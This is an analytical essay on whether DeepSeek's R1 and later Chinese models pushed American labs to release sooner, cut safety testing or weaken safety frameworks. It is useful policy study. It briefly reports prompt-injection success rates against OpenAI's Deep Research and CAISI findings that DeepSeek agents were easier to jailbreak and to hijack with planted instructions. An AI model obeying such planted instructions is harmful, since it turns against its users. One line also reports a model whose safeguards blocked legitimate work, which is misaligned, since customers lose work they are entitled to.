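Publication also affects whether labs can hold back together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing all the time is no longer worthwhile. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. In one example, a leader whose rival never slows down would lose only about 1.5% of its payoff by slowing down itself, but that is enough to keep it racing. In this middle range, firms can hold back because cheating would set off a race, but the threat weakens when they hide their progress. If a model stays internal for six months and safety research moves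 at half the firms' top speed, a firm that cheats gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. If the delay is long enough, holding back becomes impossible.

Information makes the race safer in the newer model but more dangerous in Armstrong's game. This is mostly because firms in the newer model can respond to what they learn, so seeing a rival hold back gives them a reason to keep holding back too. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can only use the information to decide how much safety to give up. Labs make many decisions over several years, which is closer to the newer model.

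Trust matters as well as visibility. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites his answer and asks what happens when each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. With too little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both would have preferred to stop together. This suggests that DeepSeek could have encouraged racing without being especially close to the frontier. American labs knew little about it, and a lab that might have trusted its familiar competitors to slow down had no particular reason to trust DeepSeek to do the same.

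It is less clear that greater danger makes firms more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of cases in which rivals deploy something that is bad for everyone. The answer depends on whether pausing prevents the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can make the world safer by pausing because the firm behind has not yet reached the dangerous level. If the rival would deploy the same thing shortly afterwards, the leader faces much the same danger whether or not it pauses, and may as well try to win.

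### More firms with the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When an industry with a fixed pool of resources splits into more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and the technology is more dangerous if it arrives. Past a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but below that market size it also makes the outcome safer, because firms can put more into both speed and safety.

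The fixed pool doesn't describe 2025 very well, because DeepSeek brought its own money and chips, and the big American companies were increasing their spending. The result about resources may be more useful. Cheaper training works a bit like a larger budget, since a lab can train the same model and have money left over. Whether the savings go to safety or to a bigger model depends partly on how crowded the market is.

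Competition can also make a firm wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms may deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, especially when their technologies are similar, but may also wait to let a rival experiment first. A fast follower does something similar when it lets the leader find out what works, as DeepSeek arguably did with o1.

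## Whether incumbent labs released products sooner

Outsiders rarely know when a lab planned to release a model. OpenAI's o3-mini is the best case for testing whether DeepSeek caused an earlier launch, because OpenAI announced the planned release timing twice before R1 came out.

### The o3-mini launch

OpenAI first showed o3-mini in December 2024, together with the larger o3. Quartz reported that OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards. OpenAI also invited outside researchers to apply to test the models for safety. Applications would close on 10 January, according to live notes by the programmer Simon Willison, which fits a launch a few weeks later.

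| Date | OpenAI | DeepSeek and the market |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | plans to launch o3-mini around the end of January | publishes V3 |
| 17 January | says o3-mini is final and will ship in "~a couple of weeks" | |
| 20 January | | releases R1 |
| 23 January | promises o3-mini to free users | |
| 26 January | promises Plus subscribers 100 queries a day | app tops the US App Store |
| 27 January | promises to "pull up some releases" | Nvidia loses 17% |
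| 31 January | releases o3-mini | |

Altman's post of 17 January, which Windows Central reproduced in full, is the most useful evidence. He wrote it three days before R1 came out, and OpenAI released o3-mini 14 days after the post. The launch was on time, judging by what OpenAI had said publicly. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* used the same posts to predict a launch that Thursday or Friday, and o3-mini launched on the Friday.

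Wired reported that OpenAI had brought the release of o3-mini forward in response to R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025). OpenAI maintained that it had kept to its original schedule, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

OpenAI could have brought o3-mini's launch forward without contradicting its public statements, for example if it had privately settled on 5 February and then moved the launch to 31 January. A large change would not fit those statements, because a launch much later than the first week of February would have missed both the December plan and the January one. So DeepSeek probably brought o3-mini forward by about a week at most, and perhaps not at all. OpenAI had also finished the model before R1 appeared, so R1 could only have shortened the last stage of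 the release.

In December OpenAI planned to release the full o3 shortly after o3-mini, but it came out later than that. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reported that Altman, answering questions on Reddit on 31 January, said o3 would take "more than a few weeks" but less than a few months. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Going To Release O3 And O4-Mini* (2025) carried his 4 April post saying that OpenAI would release o3 "after all", probably in a couple of weeks, which suggests that the company had dropped the plan at some point. It released o3 in mid-April, two and a half months after o3-mini. This delay is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI was not in a general hurry, since a general hurry should have affected its best model most.

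Altman promised to "pull up some releases" but didn't name any. He can't have meant Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, because OpenAI had already released it on 23 January. He might have meant Deep Research, a research agent built on o3 that came out a few days after o3-mini, but OpenAI hadn't announced a date for it, so there is nothing to compare the launch date with.

In the Reddit session, somebody asked Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans for future models. AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he called DeepSeek's model very good and said OpenAI would make better ones, but acknowledged that it would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years." He didn't mention an earlier launch, though the question gave him a chance to.

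Some OpenAI staff feared falling behind DeepSeek, partly because of a power struggle between the research and product groups, according to a Wired report cited in Tangermann's *OpenAI Staff Turn Guns on Each Other After DeepSeek Humiliation*. A former researcher said that DeepSeek had done similar reinforcement learning with "better data and cleaner stack" (the stack is the software used to train and run the model).

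According to SiliconANGLE, sources in the same Wired report said that OpenAI had launched o1 on software it hadn't designed for commercial use, and had given up some "experimental rigor" for speed. That launch came four months before R1, when OpenAI's main competitors were American. If the sources are right, OpenAI was already cutting corners to release products quickly, which counts against DeepSeek as the cause.

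### Free access and lower prices

OpenAI changed its access terms more visibly than its release dates. With o3-mini, it gave free ChatGPT users a reasoning model for the first time. Tangermann thought this was "almost certainly intended as a response to DeepSeek". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s ‘o3-mini’ is free for all users* shows that Altman promised free access on 23 January, four days before share prices fell, so he may have been responding to DeepSeek but not to the panic among investors.

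Altman could still have been reacting to R1, which was three days old and free to download. His post of 17 January mentioned ChatGPT and the API but not free users. Perhaps OpenAI decided on free access in the days between, or perhaps Altman had held back the news. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, was also pushing toward free access. Thurrott pointed out that by the end of January it had put o1 into its Copilot assistant at no charge.

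The message limits for paying customers give slightly better evidence than the launch date, because they departed from a plan stated publicly a few days earlier. Nobody can show a similar change to the launch date. ChatGPT Plus subscribers had been able to send 50 messages a day to o1-mini, the model that o3-mini replaced. On 26 January, according to BGR, Altman promised them 100 a day with o3-mini. In its announcement on 31 January, OpenAI (2025) set the limit at 150. Between those dates, Nvidia's shares crashed and Altman wrote his post about R1. The change in the limit was small, though, and OpenAI may simply have found that it had enough chips.

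The prices of API access, in dollars per million tokens, looked like this:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 15.00 | 60.00 |
| o1-mini | 3.00 | 12.00 |
| o3-mini | 1.10 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 |

OpenAI said that o3-mini, at its medium setting, matched o1 in maths, coding and science. A customer who needed only those things had faced a price 27 times DeepSeek's on 20 January, and faced one about twice DeepSeek's on the 31st. (For facts o3-mini was a poor substitute. Even with high effort it scored 13.8% on SimpleQA, less than half of R1's score.)

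OpenAI had presented o3-mini as the cheaper model from the start, so a large price cut was probably coming even without DeepSeek. Its announcement described the price as part of a longer decline, with the cost per token down 95% since GPT-4. R1 may have affected the exact price. But the price OpenAI had in mind on 19 January, the day before R1's release, is unknown, so nobody can say how much of the 63% reduction from o1-mini was a response to R1.

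### More visible reasoning, and open weights

The change with the best-documented link to DeepSeek was in how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI showed users, not in how soon it released products. R1 showed users its reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's so that competitors couldn't train on it. Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports Altman as saying on 31 January that DeepSeek had pushed OpenAI towards revealing more. In the Reddit session, Weil wrote that showing all of the reasoning "leads to competitive distillation", but that OpenAI knew people wanted to see it.

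Within days OpenAI compromised. Jackson's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* reports that OpenAI gave users a fuller summary of the model's reasoning but kept the original text hidden. A further processing step simplified the reasoning, removed anything unsafe and translated it into the user's language. OpenAI told TechRadar, in *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, that users had said they wanted to understand how the model reached its answers. That doesn't conflict with Altman's explanation, since many of those users had presumably just seen R1 show its reasoning.

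In the Reddit session, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on publishing model weights and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority. Weil said that OpenAI was considering publishing models that were no longer state of the art.

OpenAI took six months to act on this. On 31 March 2025 Altman announced an open-weight model, the company's first since GPT-2 in 2019, and said it would come in several months. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reports several reasons from people in the industry that didn't involve DeepSeek. Business customers wanted models they could run on their own machines. A bank, for example, might not want its data to leave its systems. Meta had become the leading Western publisher of open models, and OpenAI wanted some of that influence. Naveen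 Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, didn't see the move as a big reaction to DeepSeek, and said many in the field already knew Chinese startups were no longer behind.

OpenAI then postponed the model. In July 2025, commenters in a forum thread started by martinald (2025), *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model*, noticed that the delay coincided with Moonshot's release of Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model. One thought that OpenAI now needed a better model, while others discussed the safety tests that OpenAI had mentioned. The first comment was only a guess, but a strong rival can also lead a lab to delay a release, because releasing a model that is already second best is embarrassing. OpenAI published its open-weight models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025.

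Taboga groups gpt-oss with Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models as American answers to open-weight competition. But Google had been publishing Gemma since early 2024, so at least that family wasn't a reaction to R1. OpenAI is the clearest case of an incumbent reversing its position, and its chief executive did so publicly eleven days after R1's release.

### The other labs in early 2025

The evidence that other developers released products sooner in response to R1 is mostly the dates of their releases, and some of those dates don't support the claim. Epoch AI's *o3-mini*, a page comparing that model with its competitors, lists a Google DeepMind model released on 21 January, one day after R1. The model was an update to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model Google had first released in December, and Google can't have prepared the update in a day.

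Alibaba's timing is the most suspicious. It released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, and compared it with DeepSeek's V3. Few Chinese companies would launch a product that day without a reason. But Alibaba was another Chinese challenger rather than an incumbent lab, so even if it rushed, that is little evidence that the American companies did.

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Neither company had given a firm date that R1 could have changed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had said in 2024 that Grok 3 would be ready by the end of that year, so by his own schedule it was late. Google followed with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. All three companies must have begun work on these models well before R1 appeared, and the evidence connecting the launches to DeepSeek amounts to little more than the calendar.

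The press also reported emergency teams at Meta. Kowatek's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley’s AI landscape* reposted a TechCrunch interview in which Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Anyscale, said he "wouldn't be surprised" if many labs had war rooms, but he was guessing about other people's companies. A team at Meta that studied DeepSeek's methods would be good evidence of alarm, but it wouldn't show that Meta launched anything early.

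Meta released its next flagship model, Llama 4, on 5 April. Four days earlier, Goldman had written that it would come out at the end of the month. Few other American models came out weeks before a published date, and this date may have been a journalist's mistake rather than Meta's plan.

### Time between flagship releases

If the shock sped up the labs in general, the gaps between their main releases should have shortened. The table shows these gaps in whole months, measured between the first public versions of the models. The middle column shows each lab's gap during which R1 came out.

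| Lab | Last full gap before R1 | Gap under way at R1's release | Next gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 (GPT-4o to o1) | 7 (to o3) | 4 (to GPT-5) |
| Google | 10 (Gemini 1.5 to 2.0) | 3 (to 2.5 Pro) | 8 (to Gemini 3) |
| Anthropic | 4 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its update) | 4 (to Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 3 (to Claude 4) |
| xAI | 5 (Grok-1.5 to Grok-2) | 6 (to Grok 3) | 5 (to Grok 4) |
| Meta | 3 (Llama 3 to 3.1) | 8 (to Llama 4) | no new flagship in 2025 |

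The average gap is between five and six months in the first two columns and five months in the last. Only Google had a much shorter gap right after R1, and its next gap was long again. OpenAI and Meta, where the most alarm was reported, took longer than before.

This measure is crude because it covers only five labs and depends on which releases count as flagships. If the finished version of o1 in December 2024 counts as a separate release, OpenAI's figure falls from seven months to four. The table also can't show what would have happened without R1, since labs might have been about to slow down. But it shows no large acceleration in 2025, which ought to be visible if it had happened.

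By 2026 releases had become much more frequent. *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (alckasoc, 2026) reports eight flagship releases from eight companies between 12 and 30 April, or about one every two and a half days. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 in eleven weeks, and xAI took about as long to go from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. As the numbering suggests, these were smaller steps than the move from GPT-4o to o1, so a lab that releases twice as often isn't necessarily progressing twice as fast.

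The acceleration came more than a year after R1, and there are other good explanations for it. One is reinforcement learning, which lets a lab improve a model without repeating all of pretraining, as OpenAI seems to have done between GPT-4o and o3. Labs had started using this approach before the DeepSeek shock. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, another DeepLearning.AI article, credits o1 with starting the trend towards reasoning models in late 2024.

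Competition among American companies is another explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025) described OpenAI's testing of o3 as a sign of growing competition with Google on 17 January, when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of DeepSeek. By 2026 the labs were also using their own models for a growing share of the work of building new ones, which would shorten the gaps between releases even for a lab with no rivals.

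DeepSeek might have contributed to some of this indirectly by helping other Chinese labs catch up. Those labs account for several of the eight flagships in April 2026. This effect is plausible, but it would be slower and less dramatic than the one people described in January 2025.

### American launches after Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 allows a second test. Taboga lists the rapid release of new models among the American responses. Google introduced Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after K3, and took first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking.

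Two other launches came shortly before Moonshot released K3. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, and Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases* (2026) dates xAI's Grok 4.5 to 14 July, two days before K3. Had Moonshot released K3 a week earlier, both would have looked like responses to it.

Anthropic was also launching models at a great rate already. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, noted that Opus 5 was its fourth in less than two months, after Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 in June. Even if Mythos 5 and Fable 5 count as one launch, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI made four between 1 June and K3's release, one every eleven or twelve days. If launches came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next eight days would be

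1 − e^(−8/11.5) ≈ 50%

Adding Google's launches would raise it. So an American release within eight days of K3 was about as surprising as a coin landing heads.

Eight days is also far too short for Anthropic to have built a model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, the researcher Braden Hancock replied that even the few weeks Fable 5 had been public were too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it.

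A lab could still respond that quickly if it had a finished model waiting. Some commentators have speculated that American labs hold finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up. Taboga finds the sequence of launches consistent with this but knows of no public evidence that confirms it. If the labs do keep a reserve, a rival's launch could change release dates immediately without speeding up AI development. OpenAI was briefly in a similar position with o3-mini, which was already finished when R1 came out.

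Labs didn't have full control over their launch dates in the summer of 2026. On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations that the government had vetted, and released it widely only after the Commerce Department had reviewed it. Anthropic took Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks in June after the government restricted it. Delays like these make it harder to infer a company's intentions from its release dates.

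Anthropic's stated reasons for Opus 5 were not necessarily connected to Moonshot. Customers had complained that Fable 5 used too many tokens and ran up large bills, and that its safeguards blocked legitimate work. Opus 5 let them choose how much effort the model should spend, and Anthropic said it came close to Fable 5's abilities at half the price. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Half of that was what Anthropic already charged for Opus 4.8, so customers got a better model at the existing Opus price rather than a price cut.

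Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026) that the American labs were "clearly worried". He inferred this from their chief executives' lobbying against open-weight models. An open letter that most American labs signed on 24 July weakens this inference. According to Taboga, it set out the drawbacks of blanket restrictions on Chinese models.

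The evidence of pressure on prices is better. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, by 80%. Companies had begun to limit their use of AI because of the bills, and some were moving to Moonshot and DeepSeek. OpenAI might have had to lower its prices for such customers anyway, but the Chinese models gave them an alternative.

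## Whether labs reduced safety testing or loosened commitments

OpenAI released o3-mini about when it had said it would, but that doesn't show how carefully it tested the model. A lab can hurry and still launch on the planned date by doing less work beforehand.

A lab's care about safety is harder to measure than the speed of its releases. The best available evidence is how long testers get with a model before its release, whether the lab publishes their findings, and what the lab has promised in writing to do before it releases a dangerous model. A lab can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by testing a model for months but publishing nothing.

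### Deep Research

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025, six days after Altman promised to "pull up some releases". The agent searches the web, sometimes for half an hour, and then writes a long report. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released in any other form. Only people who paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro could use it.

OpenAI released Deep Research without a system card, a document in which a lab describes a model's dangers and the tests it ran. OpenAI had published one for o3-mini, a weaker model, two days earlier.

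Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI until October 2024, was excited to try the product but sad that OpenAI hadn't even briefly discussed red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. He couldn't tell from the announcement whether anyone had done any. Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter about AI, quoted Brundage in *We're in Deep Research* and added that he thought the launch went strongly against the spirit of promises labs had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul to publish safety information about significant new models.

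OpenAI told Mowshowitz that it had tested the underlying model before launch, rated it "medium" risk, and would publish a system card when it extended Deep Research to cheaper subscriptions. It considered a release to Pro users alone too limited to require one. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, since anyone with $200 could buy access.

OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. In it, the company repeated that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before giving Pro users access, and said it had tested selected risks further before the wider release. The card gives fairly detailed results. In a test of whether outsiders could mislead the model by planting instructions in the material it was reading, 5 of 27 attempts succeeded before OpenAI added protections, and 1 of 38 succeeded afterwards. OpenAI also rated Deep Research "medium" for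 cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. Its rules allowed it to release models rated medium or below.

OpenAI probably tested Deep Research before launching it on 2 February, though outsiders can't tell how much of the work described in the system card was done by then. Its clearer failing was publishing the results only after customers had been using the model for over three weeks.

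Mowshowitz also had the impression that OpenAI had rushed the product out because of R1, to change the conversation. He called this "completely unstated and not at all confirmed". The timing fits, but OpenAI had already published a system card late months before R1. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and didn't publish that model's system card until August, a much longer delay.

| Model | Released | Safety report |
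|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 12 weeks later |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | same day |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 23 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | none by 15 April |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | none planned |

The newsletter Obsolete reported the last two cases. OpenAI's explanation was that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. Google couldn't say the same of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model available. Labs were clearly inconsistent about publishing safety reports in early 2025, but it's hard to see a change that began with R1.

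### From months of testing to days

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers just days to evaluate new models. The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, released in 2023. One person then testing models called the new approach "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

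The complaints also concerned how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further, for instance on biology data. This takes specialized data and outside experts, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, weaker models. Testers also sometimes worked on a checkpoint, an unfinished version that OpenAI kept training, so they hadn't tested the exact version OpenAI released.

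OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models and that automated tests had sped up the work. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A spokesperson told Obsolete that describing this as reduced testing wasn't "very fair".

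OpenAI's point about its frequent releases is reasonable. By 2025 the leading labs were releasing flagship models every five or six months on average, so a lab that spent six months testing each finished model would barely have released one before the next was ready. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A small update plausibly needs less testing than a new model.

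That is a weaker defense of testing o3 for a few days, because o3 was a large step up from o1. Automated tests are good at finding anticipated problems, but people can take a while to discover new dangers. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) noted that testers found some of GPT-4's problems only after two months of testing.

Summaries of the *Financial Times* story disagree about which competitors were pressuring OpenAI. TechBriefly named DeepSeek. The Decoder wrote that, according to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, and City AM listed the same three. The Decoder's version is the most useful because it attributes the motive to people who knew about the testing. Writers who named DeepSeek may have been adding the most famous competitor of the moment. The story is decent evidence that competition shortened OpenAI's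 testing, but it mostly implicates other American labs.

### Complaints from before R1

The *Financial Times* compared GPT-4 with models released two years later, so OpenAI could have cut its testing time at any point in between. There is good evidence that it did so before January 2025. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. The sources who accused OpenAI of giving up "experimental rigor" for speed were also describing a 2024 launch, that of o1.

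Several people had left OpenAI by then with broader complaints. Jan Leike, who co-led the team that worked on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team reportedly never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "increasingly marginalized" at the company, and that his worries had begun before November 2023.

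People who resign in protest are likely to give a harsh account, and Leike and Kokotajlo were talking about OpenAI's priorities more than the length of its tests. But together with the GPT-4o report, their complaints show that DeepSeek didn't start the decline, though it might have made it worse. No public record gives the evidence needed to show that, which is how long OpenAI tested comparable models just before and just after R1. The reported testing times, a week for GPT-4o and "days" for o3, are too similar and too vague to reveal a change.

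### OpenAI's competitor clause

Large labs also publish policies that set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do before releasing a model that has them. OpenAI's policy classes a capability as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and as "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Harm counts as severe under the policy if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

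On 15 April 2025, four days after the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has really done this.
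- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

OpenAI wrote that the last condition was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, questioned two critics of the clause. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions.

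Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with making a weapon, and a careless rival's stop 50%. The fourth condition alone would let OpenAI go down to just above 50%. Anthropic could do the same if it adopted the rule, but neither could use the other as a reason to go below 50%. Labs that follow the rule therefore can't keep lowering each other's safeguards without limit. The danger is that the least careful developer sets the minimum for everyone, and that developer may have made no promises at all.

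The second condition should prevent most of this fall. If the rival's model is six months behind OpenAI's, a would-be attacker whom OpenAI turns away has to use a weaker model, so OpenAI's safeguards still prevent some harm. Under a strict reading of the condition, the leading lab could rarely use the clause. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase. Several labs could also each add a little risk while honestly judging their own share too small to matter.

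R1 would almost certainly not have triggered the clause. It was about as capable as o1, and OpenAI rated even Deep Research, which ran on a stronger model, as only medium risk. OpenAI could still have had DeepSeek in mind when it wrote the clause. It gave "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" as one reason for revising the policy, and also mentioned "continual frontier AI proliferation". Neither phrase names a lab, and by April 2025 both fitted xAI as well as DeepSeek.

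OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause by late 2026. It would have to announce doing so, and in May 2026 it still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). But there may be an easier way to relax the rules. The policy's basic requirement is for safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the update, called this standard "super vague". A company under pressure could decide that weaker safeguards were sufficient without mentioning a competitor.

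The same update loosened other rules for reasons not obviously connected to rivals. OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and said it would address this through its usage rules instead. It also dropped its promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky subjects. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the policy. The update also made improvements, including a separate category for AI that can speed up AI research.

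### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic wrote such a clause before OpenAI did. A footnote in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to regulate, but did not promise to stay safer than the other developer. In that respect the footnote, which came three months before R1, was looser than the clause OpenAI adopted after R1.

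| Date | Lab | How competitors' conduct counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | may lower safeguards if a rival reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | may adjust its security advice if similar models are widely available and haven't demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | may lower safeguards under four conditions |
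| February 2026 | Anthropic | drops its promise to pause alone |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | counts rivals' weak safeguards when judging whether its own release is acceptable |

Google DeepMind (2025) published the February 2025 version of its framework 15 days after R1 came out, so it had probably written most of it beforehand. It said that its recommended security levels would work only if the whole field applied them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more explicit about the reasoning. If similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, Google considers the extra risk from releasing its own "likely low". It applies this reasoning to misuse, such as cyberattacks. The passage doesn't include OpenAI's requirements to announce the decision and to remain safer than the rival.

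Anthropic made the largest change. Until February 2026 its policy said that if it couldn't make a sufficiently dangerous model safe enough, it would stop training more powerful ones until it could. Anthropic (2026) then replaced the policy with a version without this promise. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

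The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful lab paused while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

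This is the best documentary evidence that competition weakened a commitment to restraint, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. But the statements don't mention DeepSeek, and Anthropic made the change 13 months after R1's release, when its closest competitors were OpenAI and Google.

People disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. GovAI, an AI governance research group, stressed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company wasn't lowering any of its existing safeguards and had added regular public reports on risk, though the group's first reaction had been rather negative. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the subject closely thought the company had broken its word.

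The new policy still contains two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. They apply to models able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff or to speed up AI progress dramatically:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
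- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

A fast follower could cancel the first promise by getting close and the second by having weak safeguards. People attributed almost exactly this effect to DeepSeek in January 2025. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. If it relies on a competitor's conduct to justify going ahead despite a high level of danger across the industry, it must publish a comparison with that competitor. When this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, its board and an independent trust must also approve it.

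In July 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute has long argued for stronger action, and its panel includes several prominent critics of the labs, so its grades are open to dispute. The policy changes are easier to verify because the labs publish their policies.

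### DeepSeek's own safeguards

DeepSeek has published much less about safety than the American labs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twelve developers with published policies on severe risks, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral all received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. None of the three answered the institute's survey, which probably lowered their grades. Mistral objected that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own controls.

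In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, reported that in its tests DeepSeek's models were much more likely than American models to comply with harmful requests when someone used a common jailbreaking technique. It also found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack with planted instructions. The Commerce Department was promoting American AI at the time, so it had an interest in this result. DeepSeek published its own safety tests with its *Nature* paper the same month and rated R1's safety as moderate, similar to GPT-4o's.

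The difference between a moderate model and a good one may matter less than it seems, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Google DeepMind pointed out that anyone with a model's weights may be able to remove the safeguards trained into it. The developer also can't monitor people who run the model on their own machines.

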